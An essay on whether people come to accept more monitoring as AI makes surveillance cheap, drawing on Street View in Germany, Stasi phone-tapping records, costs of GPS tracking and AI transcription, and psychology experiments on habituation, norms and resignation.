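# How norms about acceptable monitoring shift once AI makes monitoring cheap

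## What does it mean for a norm about monitoring to shift?

Monitoring, or surveillance, is the systematic collection and analysis of information about what people do. States, employers, schools, companies and private individuals all practice it. For most of its history, it required human labor, such as a guard watching screens or a detective following a suspect. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of that work, so monitoring can spread to places where it used to cost too much. Some privacy scholars worry that people who live with more monitoring will come to accept more of it, a process they call normalization. If they are right, public objection, one of the limits on monitoring, will weaken as monitoring gets cheaper. Testing this idea requires a way to tell when a norm has changed, which is difficult.

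### Street View in Germany

In 2010 Google prepared to publish Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, for Germany's 20 largest cities. Many Germans feared for their privacy, and a broad public debate followed. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), which has lead responsibility for Google in Germany, required the company to blur faces, license plates, and the home of any resident who objected. Residents asked Google to blur 244,237 of the 8,458,084 homes in those cities, or 2.89 percent. TechRadar's *Less than 3 per cent of Germans opted-out of Street View*, which reported the figure, took it as a sign that few people minded. Peter Schaar, then head of the country's data protection watchdog, called the same number high in AP's *Google* (2010). Google stopped updating its German pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Germany vs Google* (2024), Street View had photographed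 roads in 83 countries by its tenth anniversary but still lacked pictures of most of Germany.

In July 2023 Google deleted the old pictures and put up new ones under the same blurring rules. The new pictures drew public interest but no critical debate comparable to the one in 2010, according to HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024). HmbBfDI thought this might point to a changed attitude toward digital technology, but added that Germans still object in far greater numbers than people elsewhere.

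The change may reflect approval or habit. In a survey Google ran before the relaunch, 91 percent of respondents rated Street View positively (9to5Google, 2023). But Google had an interest in the answer, and a person can enjoy looking up a hotel on Street View while disliking the picture of her own house. Johannes Caspar, who ran the Hamburg office for 12 years, said on leaving that people take the use of data for granted partly out of habit, and that no kind of data processing since Street View had met such broad resistance. In the same interview, summarized by GRC World Forums, he also described a massive increase in complaints, mostly about individual cases. Complaints rose again in 2023, to 2,537 from 2,160 the year before (HmbBfDI, 2024). Germans still objected to what companies do with their data, but mostly as individuals rather than together.

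A change in attitudes may explain only part of the drop in objections. The old objections lapsed when the new pictures went up, according to the press release *Google Street View* (2024), so a household that objected in 2010 and did nothing in 2023 now looks like one that does not mind. Since July 28, 2026, Google has also required proof of address from anyone who wants a house blurred, according to *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (2026), a notice from Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner. A fall in requests after that date could simply reflect the extra paperwork. Even at the height of the 2010 debate, about 97 percent of households in the 20 cities made no request.

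### What people do and what they think right

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of belief that are both called norms. A descriptive norm is a belief about what is commonly done, such as that most shops have cameras. An injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve of or ought to do, such as that shops should not put cameras in changing rooms. When monitoring spreads, descriptive norms change almost automatically, because people can see the cameras. It is less certain that injunctive norms will follow. If they do so gradually and without a public decision, the result is norm drift.

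The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of how the two kinds of belief work together. In her account, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). How many is "enough" varies from person to person. Bicchieri distinguishes both expectations from a person's own view of what is right, and the evidence suggests that what people think others demand often guides behavior when their own view does not. People can also badly misjudge what others think, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords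 would.

Suppose the residents of a street share an unwritten rule against filming one another's front doors. One household puts up a doorbell camera, and within a year six households have one. The others no longer expect their neighbors to keep the rule, and on Bicchieri's account they therefore lose their own reason for keeping it. The norm has collapsed, although perhaps nobody on the street has come to think that filming the neighbors is right.

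There may also have been no norm to begin with. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article on how American law normalizes surveillance, takes up the legal scholar Harry Surden's argument that cost and effort long protected privacy so reliably that legislators saw no need for a rule. In Bicchieri's terms, people had an empirical expectation that nobody would record all their movements, but no occasion to form the normative expectation that nobody should. When the cost falls and few people protest, it would be more accurate to say that a barrier has gone and people have yet to work out what they think than to say that a norm has weakened.

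### The same camera in a bank and in a classroom

Norms about monitoring also usually apply to particular settings rather than to monitoring in general. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information and privacy, built a theory around this point in response to surveillance in public places, which older theories handled poorly because they treated anything visible to passers-by as open to collection. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum 2004) proposed that gathering information about people is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum 2019) lists five things that such a norm specifies: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (with consent, say, or in confidence, or under a warrant). A change in any of the five may break the norm,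 even if nothing else looks different. For example, a video camera in a square records only what a pedestrian could see, but the terms have changed because watching is no longer reciprocal: the people in the square cannot see who is watching them.

The theory explains why people can accept a camera in a bank and reject the same model in a classroom. In the bank, it records customers at a counter, and security staff keep the footage and view it after a robbery. In the classroom, it records children giving wrong answers and making jokes, the footage may reach a principal, a parent or a software company, and the children have no right to stay away. Recording also helps the bank keep its money safe, but it works against the purpose of a lesson, because pupils who know that someone may replay their mistakes have a reason to keep quiet.

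Surveys that ignore these details are hard to interpret. Nissenbaum cites two large studies in which researchers systematically varied the details of short scenarios. Respondents paid attention to all five elements, and when a description left some out, people could read it differently. The question "Do you support cameras in public places?" leaves out most of them, and its meaning changes over time. A respondent in 2000 might have pictured a tape that a guard wiped every week, while a respondent in 2026 may picture footage that software can search for a face. If support stays level between those dates, people are arguably tolerating more than before, and support may fall even if their norm hasn't moved.

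### Four reasons for not objecting

Tolerance is the most intrusive monitoring that a person will put up with without objecting, and it can reflect quite different states of mind. Someone who says nothing about the cameras on the main street may approve of them, merely expect them, be resigned to them, or no longer notice them.

| State | What the person thinks | A question that would detect it |
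|---|---|---|
| Approval | The cameras ought to be there. | "If the town voted tomorrow on keeping the cameras, how would you vote?" |
| Expectation | Places like this usually have cameras. | "Out of ten towns like this one, how many do you think have street cameras?" |
| Resignation | The cameras ought to go, but objecting is useless. | "Would you rather the cameras were gone?" Then, to those who say yes: "Could people like you get the council to remove them?" |
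| Inattention | Nothing in particular. | "How many cameras did you pass on your way here?" The interviewer compares the answer with a count. |

Expectation can accompany inattention, approval or resignation. Inattention is the easiest to miss because any question about cameras reminds people that the cameras exist, so the interviewer has to ask about inattention first. Although approval and resignation are opposites, neither leads to complaints, so a researcher who counts complaints or requests to blur a house cannot tell them apart.

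Scholars of normalization disagree about which of these to expect. Selinger (2021), in *Normalizing Surveillance*, argues from findings in moral psychology that widespread surveillance will typically lead people to view it favorably. *Privacy Nicks* argues instead that "with acclimation comes resignation." The difference matters politically because people who approve of the cameras will defend them against a campaign for removal, while people who are resigned may join the campaign once they think it can win. Pluralistic ignorance can keep resigned residents from learning that it could win, if each mistakes the others' silence for approval.

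### How studies can mislead

Even with the right question, a researcher has to show that exposure (how much monitoring a person lives under) came before tolerance. Researchers commonly try to do this in five ways.

In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times, which is the most direct way to see minds change. The main weakness is that people drop out, and those who dislike surveillance may drop out sooner because the researchers keep track of them. If 20 opponents quit a hypothetical panel of 60 supporters of cameras and 40 opponents, support rises from 60 to 75 percent without anyone changing their mind.

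A repeated cross-section avoids dropouts because researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. But the population changes as older people die and newcomers arrive, so the average answer can change even if no individual changes their mind.

Researchers can also survey a place before and after it installs cameras, but other events between the surveys may also change people's views. Towns often buy cameras after a frightening crime, and the fear may have raised support for cameras before any were installed.

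Comparing age groups takes only one survey. But if young people are more tolerant of monitoring, a single survey can't show whether that is because they grew up with cameras or because they are young, in which case they will become less tolerant with age.

Exposure to monitoring varies most between countries, but so do other factors, including trust in the police and how safe it is to answer an interviewer honestly.

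Several of these designs share a problem, which is that places and people often choose their exposure to monitoring. The numbers in the following example are invented. In 2015, two towns, Alder and Birch, have no street cameras, and interviewers ask residents of both whether they would accept them. Each council then follows its voters, so Alder installs cameras and Birch does not. The interviewers return to both towns in 2025.

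| Share who accept street cameras (invented) | 2015 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (cameras installed in 2016) | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Birch (no cameras) | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

The best estimate of the cameras' effect on acceptance is zero, because acceptance rose by 6 points both in Alder, which installed them, and in Birch, which did not. A researcher who studied only Alder, before and after, would wrongly attribute its 6-point rise to the cameras. One who compared the towns only in 2025 would find Alder 20 points more tolerant and might conclude that living with cameras makes people accept them, but that gap existed before the cameras and is the reason Alder has them.

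Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It works only if tolerance in the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the cameras, and it fails if residents of Alder who hate cameras move to Birch. The bias can also run the other way. When a government puts cameras in districts that distrust the police, those districts will look less tolerant than the rest, and researchers may miss a real increase in tolerance.

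### Learning, or losing the standard

Even if a study gets all of this right and finds that exposure raises tolerance, the result could have two very different explanations, leaving aside the psychological details.

A norm may shift because people have learned something. If they feared that cameras would lead to blackmail or harassment and then saw neither for years, it is reasonable for them to change their minds, and the new norm deserves as much respect as the old one. But their evidence is incomplete, because some harms are hard to see. When someone stays away from a demonstration because of the cameras, for example, nobody else experiences that harm.

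Or people may have lost the standard they would have used to object. *Privacy Nicks* describes how this could happen through small steps, each with little risk of immediate harm. Facial recognition in one grocery store exposes shoppers only a little more than before, but it would be oppressive in every building a person enters. If people compare each step only with the one before it, they may never judge the total change. On this account, the absence of harm at each step is real but is poor evidence about where the steps lead. Courts that define privacy by what people reasonably expect would then protect less privacy as the public came to expect less.

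Contextual integrity has the same difficulty because it starts from existing norms. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, reports the legal scholar Lisa Austin's objection that once a society is used to public surveillance, the theory cannot explain why that surveillance is wrong on privacy grounds. Nissenbaum's partial answer is that existing norms get only the benefit of the doubt, and an evaluator must also ask whose interests a practice serves, which political values it affects, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum concedes that established practices may merely suit the powerful, and hopes that these questions will expose "the tyranny of convention." They can do so only while people still remember what the setting is for, and a generation that has never sat in an unrecorded classroom may have a different idea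 of what lessons are supposed to do.

The two explanations make different predictions. Someone who has learned that ordinary street cameras did no harm doesn't yet know whether the same is true of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and should judge it afresh. They should also turn against the cameras if reporters show that police officers used them to follow former partners. Someone who has lost the standard will judge facial recognition by how far it goes beyond the cameras already on the street, and is more likely to see the officers' conduct as a few people's misuse of a normal tool. Both people would give the same answer in a survey that covered only approval of the existing cameras.

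## How does AI make monitoring cheap?

Monitoring requires collecting information and then watching, listening to or reading it. Collection became cheap decades before review did. A tape recorder could run all night by itself, but a person had to play the tape back to find out what was on it. The number of people a state or an employer could monitor therefore depended on how many listeners it could pay.

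### More tapes than listeners

The Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, tried to get around this limit by hiring. In October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for almost 600, according to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from Germany's federal archives (Bundesarchiv). Another 189,000 people, about one East German in 100, were secret informers, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Staff and informers together made up about one person in 59. Not all of them watched people, since the staff included passport officers and shop assistants in the party leaders' housing estate. After 1983 the Stasi could barely grow because the state was short of money.

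Even with all these people, the Stasi recorded far more than it could analyze. In the 1960s its listeners transcribed phone calls by hand, rewinding the tapes repeatedly to separate useful remarks from family gossip, according to Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*. Automatic recorders later let it capture more calls. The Leipzig office tapped 177,702 calls in 1985 and 248,325 in the first nine months of 1989. From those 248,325 calls it produced 14,945 transcripts, or one for every 17 calls. The office in Karl-Marx-Stadt produced one for every 43. Someone had to listen to the calls to find out which ones interested the Stasi, and presumably most did not.

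Historians disagree about how many calls the Stasi could tap at once. The Bundesarchiv puts the maximum at 4,000 in the late 1980s, while Schmole gives nearly 20,000 for East Berlin alone. Even at the lower figure, the Stasi had far too few people to analyze the recordings.

Digital technology made the mismatch worse. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data in bulk. Ball (2026), who worked on the original reporting, writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency could not analyze that much data in real time. Ball makes a similar point about London, where cameras are everywhere but nobody watches the footage.

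### From five cars to one tracker

Following a single suspect was already much cheaper by then. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what US federal agents would spend to secretly follow one car for 28 days. They counted wages, running costs and service fees, but not equipment.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 |
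| One car with two agents, following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location supplied by the carrier | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The beeper saves relatively little because two agents still have to drive behind the suspect. Two agents spend an hour installing a GPS device and an hour removing it, and the only other cost is a $40 subscription. Following the suspect with five cars costs 770 times as much as using the GPS device.

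The comparison grew out of *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about 28 days of GPS tracking, in which Justice Samuel Alito, like Surden, treated the cost of surveillance as a practical protection of privacy. To make up for the loss of this protection, Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat the use of a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance at least tenfold. Because this test relies on cost rather than public expectations, it would not weaken as people got used to being tracked.

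These prices are now out of date, and they leave out the cost of reviewing the data. Someone still had to go through a month of GPS coordinates to notice, for example, that the car stopped outside the same house every Tuesday. AI has since made that review cheap too.

### What the software does

The process often starts with transcription. According to OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe*, the 2026 speech-to-text model of that name handles recordings in which people switch between languages, and users can supply keywords to help it recognize unusual terms. An investigator could supply surnames or street names, for instance.

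For pictures, the equivalent step is matching. Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists, and reports a match when two lists are close enough. The operator chooses how close, and a looser setting finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. London's Metropolitan Police use NEC's NeoFace software to do this with live video. The Stasi tried something similar with voices, but its staff had to classify the samples by dialect and sound, and Schmole reports that the collection reached only about 2,000 voices.

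Objects are often easier to match than faces, and license plates are the easiest because each one is unique. Flock Safety, an American company, scans 20 billion vehicles a month with its license-plate readers, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. Its software compares the plates with lists of wanted cars and alerts police within seconds of a match.

A match becomes more useful when software links it to other records. Flock pools its scans in a searchable nationwide database, so a police officer in one town can find out where a car has been in another. In Bavaria, the police use VeRA, a system built on software from the American company Palantir, to search several police databases at once. Starting from a plate, police can find the car's owner, the owner's address, and everyone who has reported a crime at that address.

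Plain-language search lets an investigator look for something nobody labeled in advance. Developers train a model on captioned pictures until a picture and its description produce similar lists of numbers. An officer can then type "white van with a ladder on the roof" and get the matching images. Flock sells such a tool under the name FreeForm. Many American police departments combine their cameras, plate readers and gunshot detectors in real-time crime centers. The law review article *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes video analytics as the core of these centers, which use it to respond to emergencies and investigate past crimes.

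Finally, software can condense the material and pick out what seems to need attention. Draft One, from the police supplier Axon, turns body-camera audio into a draft report. Gaggle, which many American school districts use, scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence and alerts staff. Mistakes become harder to catch at this stage because whoever reads the summary or alert may never look at the original.

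### The price of a year of speech

How cheap this has become depends on the task, but a rough calculation is possible for speech. It covers the cost of transcribing and summarizing everything one person says in a year, at the prices that OpenAI listed in autumn 2026. The assumptions are as follows:

- The person speaks for two hours a day at 150 words a minute. This is a guess, not a measurement.
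- Other software has already removed silence and other people's voices, at no cost.
- GPT Transcribe converts the speech to text for $0.0045 a minute.
- GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost language model, turns each day's transcript into a 300-word summary. It costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output. Tokens are the word fragments that such models process, and three words make about four tokens.
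- The instructions to the model, and any text it generates while working out the summary, add nothing to the bill. In practice they would add a little.

| Step | Amount per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the speech | 43,800 minutes | $197.10 |
| Processing the transcripts | 8.76 million tokens | $0.88 |
| Writing the summaries | 146,000 tokens | $0.07 |
| Total | | $198.05 |

For a city of one million people, the total is about $198 million a year. The cost doubles for someone who talks twice as much. For recordings with several voices, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a model that separates the speakers at $0.006 a minute, which raises the yearly total from about $198 to about $264 per person.

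Human listeners would cost far more. Listening once to one person's 730 hours of speech would cost $36,500 at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani estimated for a federal agent. Listening to everyone in the city would take 365,000 full-time listeners, more than one for every three residents.

Still, $198 million is a lot of money for a city, and almost all of it pays for transcription. Emails and chat messages are already text, so summarizing the same number of words in them would cost only 95 cents per person, or less than $1 million for the whole city. A government with a small budget could summarize everybody's messages and transcribe the speech of only the people who interest it. Transcribing the speech of one resident in 100 would cost about $2 million.

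The price of summarizing has also been falling quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 percent, three weeks after introducing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A year of summaries would have cost about $9.60 on that model before the cut and $1.93 after it. On GPT-6 Luna, it would cost 95 cents. A government could also run an open model on its own computers instead of buying from OpenAI.

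### Costs that remain

The calculation covers only analysis. Recording everything a million people say would require a microphone near each of them, and access to what it picks up. Much other information is already collected for different reasons: people type messages, call centers record calls, and shops film their aisles. Storage is a smaller obstacle, at least for text. A year of one person's transcripts would take about 40 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

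Checking for errors could cost more than the analysis itself. Suppose, for illustration, that software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 daily summaries as suspicious. In a city of one million, that makes 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes half an hour to check, the city needs more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts every day. An agency can save that money by not checking, but then its mistakes harm the people it monitors. In Arkansas, police held a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a plate reader mistakenly flagged their car as stolen (*An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

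Acting on correct results also takes labor, because somebody has to question, arrest or dismiss the person identified. Ball argues that only policy and budget priorities now prevent all-pervasive surveillance. The calculation supports this for written messages, but for speech the budget would have to cover much more than software.

### When nobody has to choose whom to watch

When following someone cost $275 an hour, somebody had to decide that the person was worth the expense. If analysis costs a few cents, recording everyone can be easier than choosing whom to record, so monitoring becomes the default and an official needs a reason to switch it off. Monitoring can then become common without anyone having asked the public, which could start norms drifting.

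Monitoring by default also covers people whom nobody suspects. The Stasi always tied phone taps to particular people or numbers, though it opened mail more broadly, according to the Bundesarchiv. A plate reader, by contrast, records every passing car. Most drivers will never hear from the police about it, so they have no bad experience of their own to complain about. But a system that records everyone gives everyone a reason to care about its rules, and Americans have organized against plate readers.

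People have a harder time knowing what monitoring they are agreeing to when recordings can be searched later. The Stasi was short of tape, so it transcribed what it wanted and soon erased the recordings. With cheap storage, an investigator can look up where someone was on a day when nobody was interested in them. Suppose a resident accepts street cameras because of burglaries. Five years later, a new government searches the same footage for people who attended a political meeting. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient of the footage and the conditions for sharing it have changed, but it is too late for the resident to avoid being filmed.

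Monitoring has also become harder to notice. East Germans took clicks on the phone line and slow or damaged letters as signs of the Stasi, often wrongly. Some sealed their envelopes with extra care, used public telephones or sent ironic greetings to whoever was listening in. A camera that gains face recognition through a software update looks the same as before, and *Privacy Nicks* points to cameras and sensors in doorbells, glasses and watches. People can't object to or get used to monitoring they don't know about. If a survey finds that tolerance stayed level while exposure to monitoring rose, the respondents may not have known about the change.

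## Why might exposure change what people accept?

People who know they are monitored could come to tolerate it for several reasons. They may stop noticing it, conclude that it must be acceptable because it is widespread, come to see it more favorably because they cannot avoid it, or give up objecting. Researchers have tested most of these mechanisms, but often in small or artificial experiments, and several of the best-known experiments did not involve monitoring.

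### Getting used to cameras at home

Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated. Someone who moves next to a railway line may soon sleep through the trains without thinking any better of them. Similarly, people could feel less uneasy about cameras over time while still believing they should be removed.

In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) studied twelve people in ten Finnish households that had volunteered for surveillance. The researchers installed video cameras with microphones and logged what the occupants did with their computers, smartphones, televisions and customer cards. Most participants were in their twenties and half were students, according to CNN. They filled in a questionnaire every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

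Ten of the twelve eventually said they had got used to the lack of privacy. Their reactions leveled off after about three months, according to the researchers' press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). But they had not come to like it. All but one had found the surveillance annoying, worrying or even infuriating. They minded the logging of their computers as much as the cameras filming them naked or having sex. Some feared that someone would edit the footage to misrepresent them. One household quit after six months, saying the loss of privacy had grown unbearable.

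Almost everyone also changed their habits to control what the equipment recorded. Some hid from the sensors or did certain things outside the home, and some went to internet cafés to search the web. The researchers think these changes explain why the reactions leveled off. If so, the participants partly got used to less surveillance than the researchers had installed. Those who left home to use a search engine went to some trouble for privacy, which counts against CNN's conclusion that privacy "may not be so valuable after all." People on a monitored street or at a monitored desk may be unable to avoid being recorded in these ways, and could react differently.

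The sample was also tiny and unusual. Even if the twelve participants had been chosen at random, 10 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. They had answered an internet advertisement, so people who hate cameras were probably missing. They had also agreed to the surveillance, knew who was behind it and could leave. Oulasvirta pointed out to CNN that nobody volunteers for the surveillance that comes with a new television.

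If habituation explains tolerance in public places, distress should fall in the first months after cameras appear and then level off, while people's opinions of the cameras change little. The distress should return when the monitoring changes, for example when a familiar camera starts recording sound.

### From common to right

People may also take the spread of a practice as evidence that it is acceptable. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested this idea in nine experiments, none of which involved monitoring. Participants watched people play a game in which each player received money and chose how much to keep and how much to invest for the group's benefit. They then judged whether the choices were right and whether the players deserved a fine. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common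 it is* (2017), participants judged generosity more favorably than selfishness, but they judged either one more favorably when most players did it.

Lindström and colleagues also simulated a population of people who judge this way. Its norms were stable but could change suddenly. A practice seems right while most people follow it, so they keep following it. Once enough of them switch, the alternative starts to seem right. Neighbors on a street with a few doorbell cameras might disapprove of them for years, then change their minds quickly as most homes got one.

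More recent experiments suggest that commonness mainly changes what people think *others* approve of. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) gave more than 2,200 participants short descriptions of everyday conduct, such as talking in a library or cheating on a test. Participants rated each act before and after learning that either 20 or 80 percent of the people in the story did it. Learning that an act was common raised their estimate of other people's approval by 0.81 standard deviations, a large effect, but changed their own view of how moral it was by only 0.007. The 80 percent and 20 percent groups differed by 24 to 30 points out of 100 in their estimates of other people's approval, and by 1 to 6 points in their own moral views.

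The two teams may have got different results because Deutchman and colleagues asked about familiar acts, on which people already had opinions. In an investment game, people have little to judge by except what the other players do. Participants' own views changed more on matters of convention, such as talking in a library, than on harmful acts, such as stealing a colleague's lunch. People who regard cameras as a matter of custom may therefore be easier to sway than people who regard them as harmful.

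*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports a similar link in survey data from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries. People who thought conduct such as cheating on taxes was frequent tended to find it more justified. But this may be partly because people who cheat on taxes prefer to think that everybody does.

Monitoring differs from these cases because the people who live with it often did not choose it. Players in a game decide how to behave, so their behavior is some evidence of what they approve of, whereas street cameras become common because a council or a company installs them. If residents still infer approval from how common the cameras are, their estimates of their neighbors' approval should rise faster than their own approval. A town could then develop pluralistic ignorance, with residents overestimating how much others approve.

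### When a plan becomes a fact

People also tend to view an arrangement more favorably once it exists. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether this tendency strengthens when a change takes effect. The three field studies, none of which involved monitoring, were about a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017.

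The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that San Franciscans surveyed just after the bottle ban began found it less inconvenient, and less of an infringement on their rights, than those surveyed just before. In Ontario, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where it would be banned, such as parks and restaurant patios. Those surveyed again after the ban began recalled doing less of their smoking there than they had first reported, while those surveyed again shortly before it began gave the same estimate both times. The first group had apparently adjusted their memories so that the ban seemed to affect them less.

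A change like the one in San Francisco could happen because people find a policy better once they experience it, so Laurin used Trump's inauguration to test that explanation. A nationally representative sample of 621 Americans gave their views of Trump's presidency in December 2016, a week before the inauguration, and again just after it. Their views became more positive once he took office, whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion. This was true even among people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration. The change was associated with a feeling that the presidency had become real.

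*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports Laurin's conclusion that polls about a planned policy overestimate the opposition it will meet. If that applies to cameras, residents' tolerance should jump when the council switches them on, before any footage helps solve a crime or embarrasses someone. A trial that the town can still cancel should have a smaller effect, because people rationalize most when they feel stuck. But Laurin measured attitudes within days of each change, so the findings don't show how long the improvement lasts.

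### Starting without privacy

People's starting position can also affect how much they value privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, where 349 women took a short survey in return for a gift card. The study used a $10 card that kept purchases anonymous and a $12 card that linked purchases to the women's names. Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

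| Starting position | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Had the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, with the identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Had the identified card and could swap it | 9.7% |

All four groups faced the same two options, an anonymous $10 card and an identified $12 card. A shopper who valued anonymity at more than $2 should have ended up with the $10 card whichever card she held first. The researchers assigned shoppers to the groups at random, so each group should have had about the same share of such shoppers. Yet shoppers who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started with the identified card. Swapping took almost no effort, since both bins of cards were within reach. Shoppers also evidently understood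 the choice, because in a fifth group, where the anonymous card was worth $12 and the identified card $10, 95.7 percent took the anonymous one.

Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this could become a "vicious (or virtuous) circle" in which people who feel they have little privacy care less about it and give away more data, which leaves them feeling they have even less privacy. The experiment tested only the first step. The shoppers held their first card for a few minutes, and the researchers didn't check whether giving up their purchase data made them care less about privacy afterward.

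Still, this experiment is more relevant than a smoking ban because it concerned the collection of personal information. People may demand much more money to give up privacy they have than they would pay to gain privacy they lack. If cheap AI makes monitoring the default, more people will start without privacy. Residents of a town that has never had street cameras should then resist them more strongly than residents of an otherwise identical town would campaign to remove existing ones.

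### Giving up

Turow, Hennessy and Draper reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) that most Americans were resigned to giving up their data. More than half did not want to lose control over their information but believed they had already lost it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*. Marketers had claimed that customers who hand over data for a discount consider it a fair trade. Turow and colleagues rejected this partly because respondents who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to accept the discount. But those respondents may have made an informed judgment that the discount was worth the risk, so the answers about lost control are better evidence of resignation.

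Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe digital resignation as a rational response to surveillance by companies, and argue that routine business practices encourage it. For example, companies often make the settings that limit data collection deliberately confusing, according to Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025). A customer who gives up on the settings learns that trying is a waste of time, and the company keeps collecting data whether or not the customer approves.

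Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, found a similar attitude toward surveillance by the British state. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks, they held ten focus groups with 52 people in England and Wales and interviewed activists from 11 organizations or movements. Many participants were uneasy about mass surveillance, but they thought terrorism and crime partly justified it, and they felt unable to change it. One young man said, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

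Dencik and Cable call this condition surveillance realism, after the writer Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism," the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. The activists shared much of it. They criticized state surveillance, but most were not surprised by the leaks and left the issue to specialists in digital rights. Some avoided encryption because secrecy seemed to conflict with running an open, inclusive campaign.

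Ignorance may also explain part of the muted response. Several participants confused Snowden with Chelsea Manning or Julian Assange, and few knew what the leaks contained. The researchers spoke to each group only once, so they could not tell whether anyone had been more defiant before.

People who had felt the effects of state surveillance were more worried about it. Members of ethnic minorities, and others who knew of surveillance in their own communities, raised more explicit concerns than other people did. Young Muslims in Cardiff said that the government was targeting Muslims. These findings don't fit a simple link between exposure and tolerance. Most people under mass surveillance never notice a consequence, and those who do may become less accepting of it.

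If people are silent about a camera network because they are resigned to it, their disapproval should stay high in surveys while complaints fall. One successful campaign against the cameras could then lead many more people to object openly.

### Growing up with monitoring

A society's tolerance can also rise without anyone changing their mind, as people who grew up with cameras replace people who did not. To use invented numbers, suppose that 40 percent of adults born before street cameras accept them, compared with 60 percent of those born later, and that each year people from the later group replace people from the earlier group equal to 1.5 percent of the adult population. Acceptance would rise by 0.3 percentage points a year, or 6 points in 20 years.

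Researchers cannot assign children to grow up with or without cameras, so the evidence is indirect. Deutchman and colleagues cite experiments in which children as young as four inferred what people ought to do from what people commonly do. Kahle and Beatty (1987), in *Cognitive Consequences of Legislating Postpurchase Behavior*, studied a law requiring bottle deposits. They questioned 150 students more than once and found signs that those who were used to returning bottles later came to favor returning them. Students in Oregon, which had such a law, were also more pro-ecological. But Oregonians may have passed the law because they already cared about the environment, just as the invented town of Alder bought cameras because its residents already liked them.

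If growing up with monitoring explains rising tolerance, people who are relaxed about license-plate readers when young should still be relaxed about them at 50.

### What pushes tolerance down

Other reactions to exposure can make people less tolerant. One is reactance, psychologists' term for resistance to a perceived loss of freedom. The Helsinki household that quit may be an example, since its members found the surveillance harder to bear over time. Outside monitoring, resistance to Chile's 2019 ban on plastic bags came from disruption and emotional overload rather than apathy, according to Third Sector's *New study reveals consumer resistance to plastic bans*. San Franciscans warmed to a fairly similar ban as soon as it began, but the Chilean case shows that the status quo effect does not always overcome resistance.

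Reactance should be strongest when people suddenly and visibly lose something they were used to. A new camera above a school gate might provoke it, while new software in an old camera might not.

Tolerance can also depend on whether surveillance works. Dencik and Cable's participants often defended it as a way to stop terrorists and criminals. People who accept cameras for that reason have reason to change their minds if burglaries continue. People who are merely resigned to the cameras, or no longer notice them, have less reason to be disappointed because they never expected a benefit.

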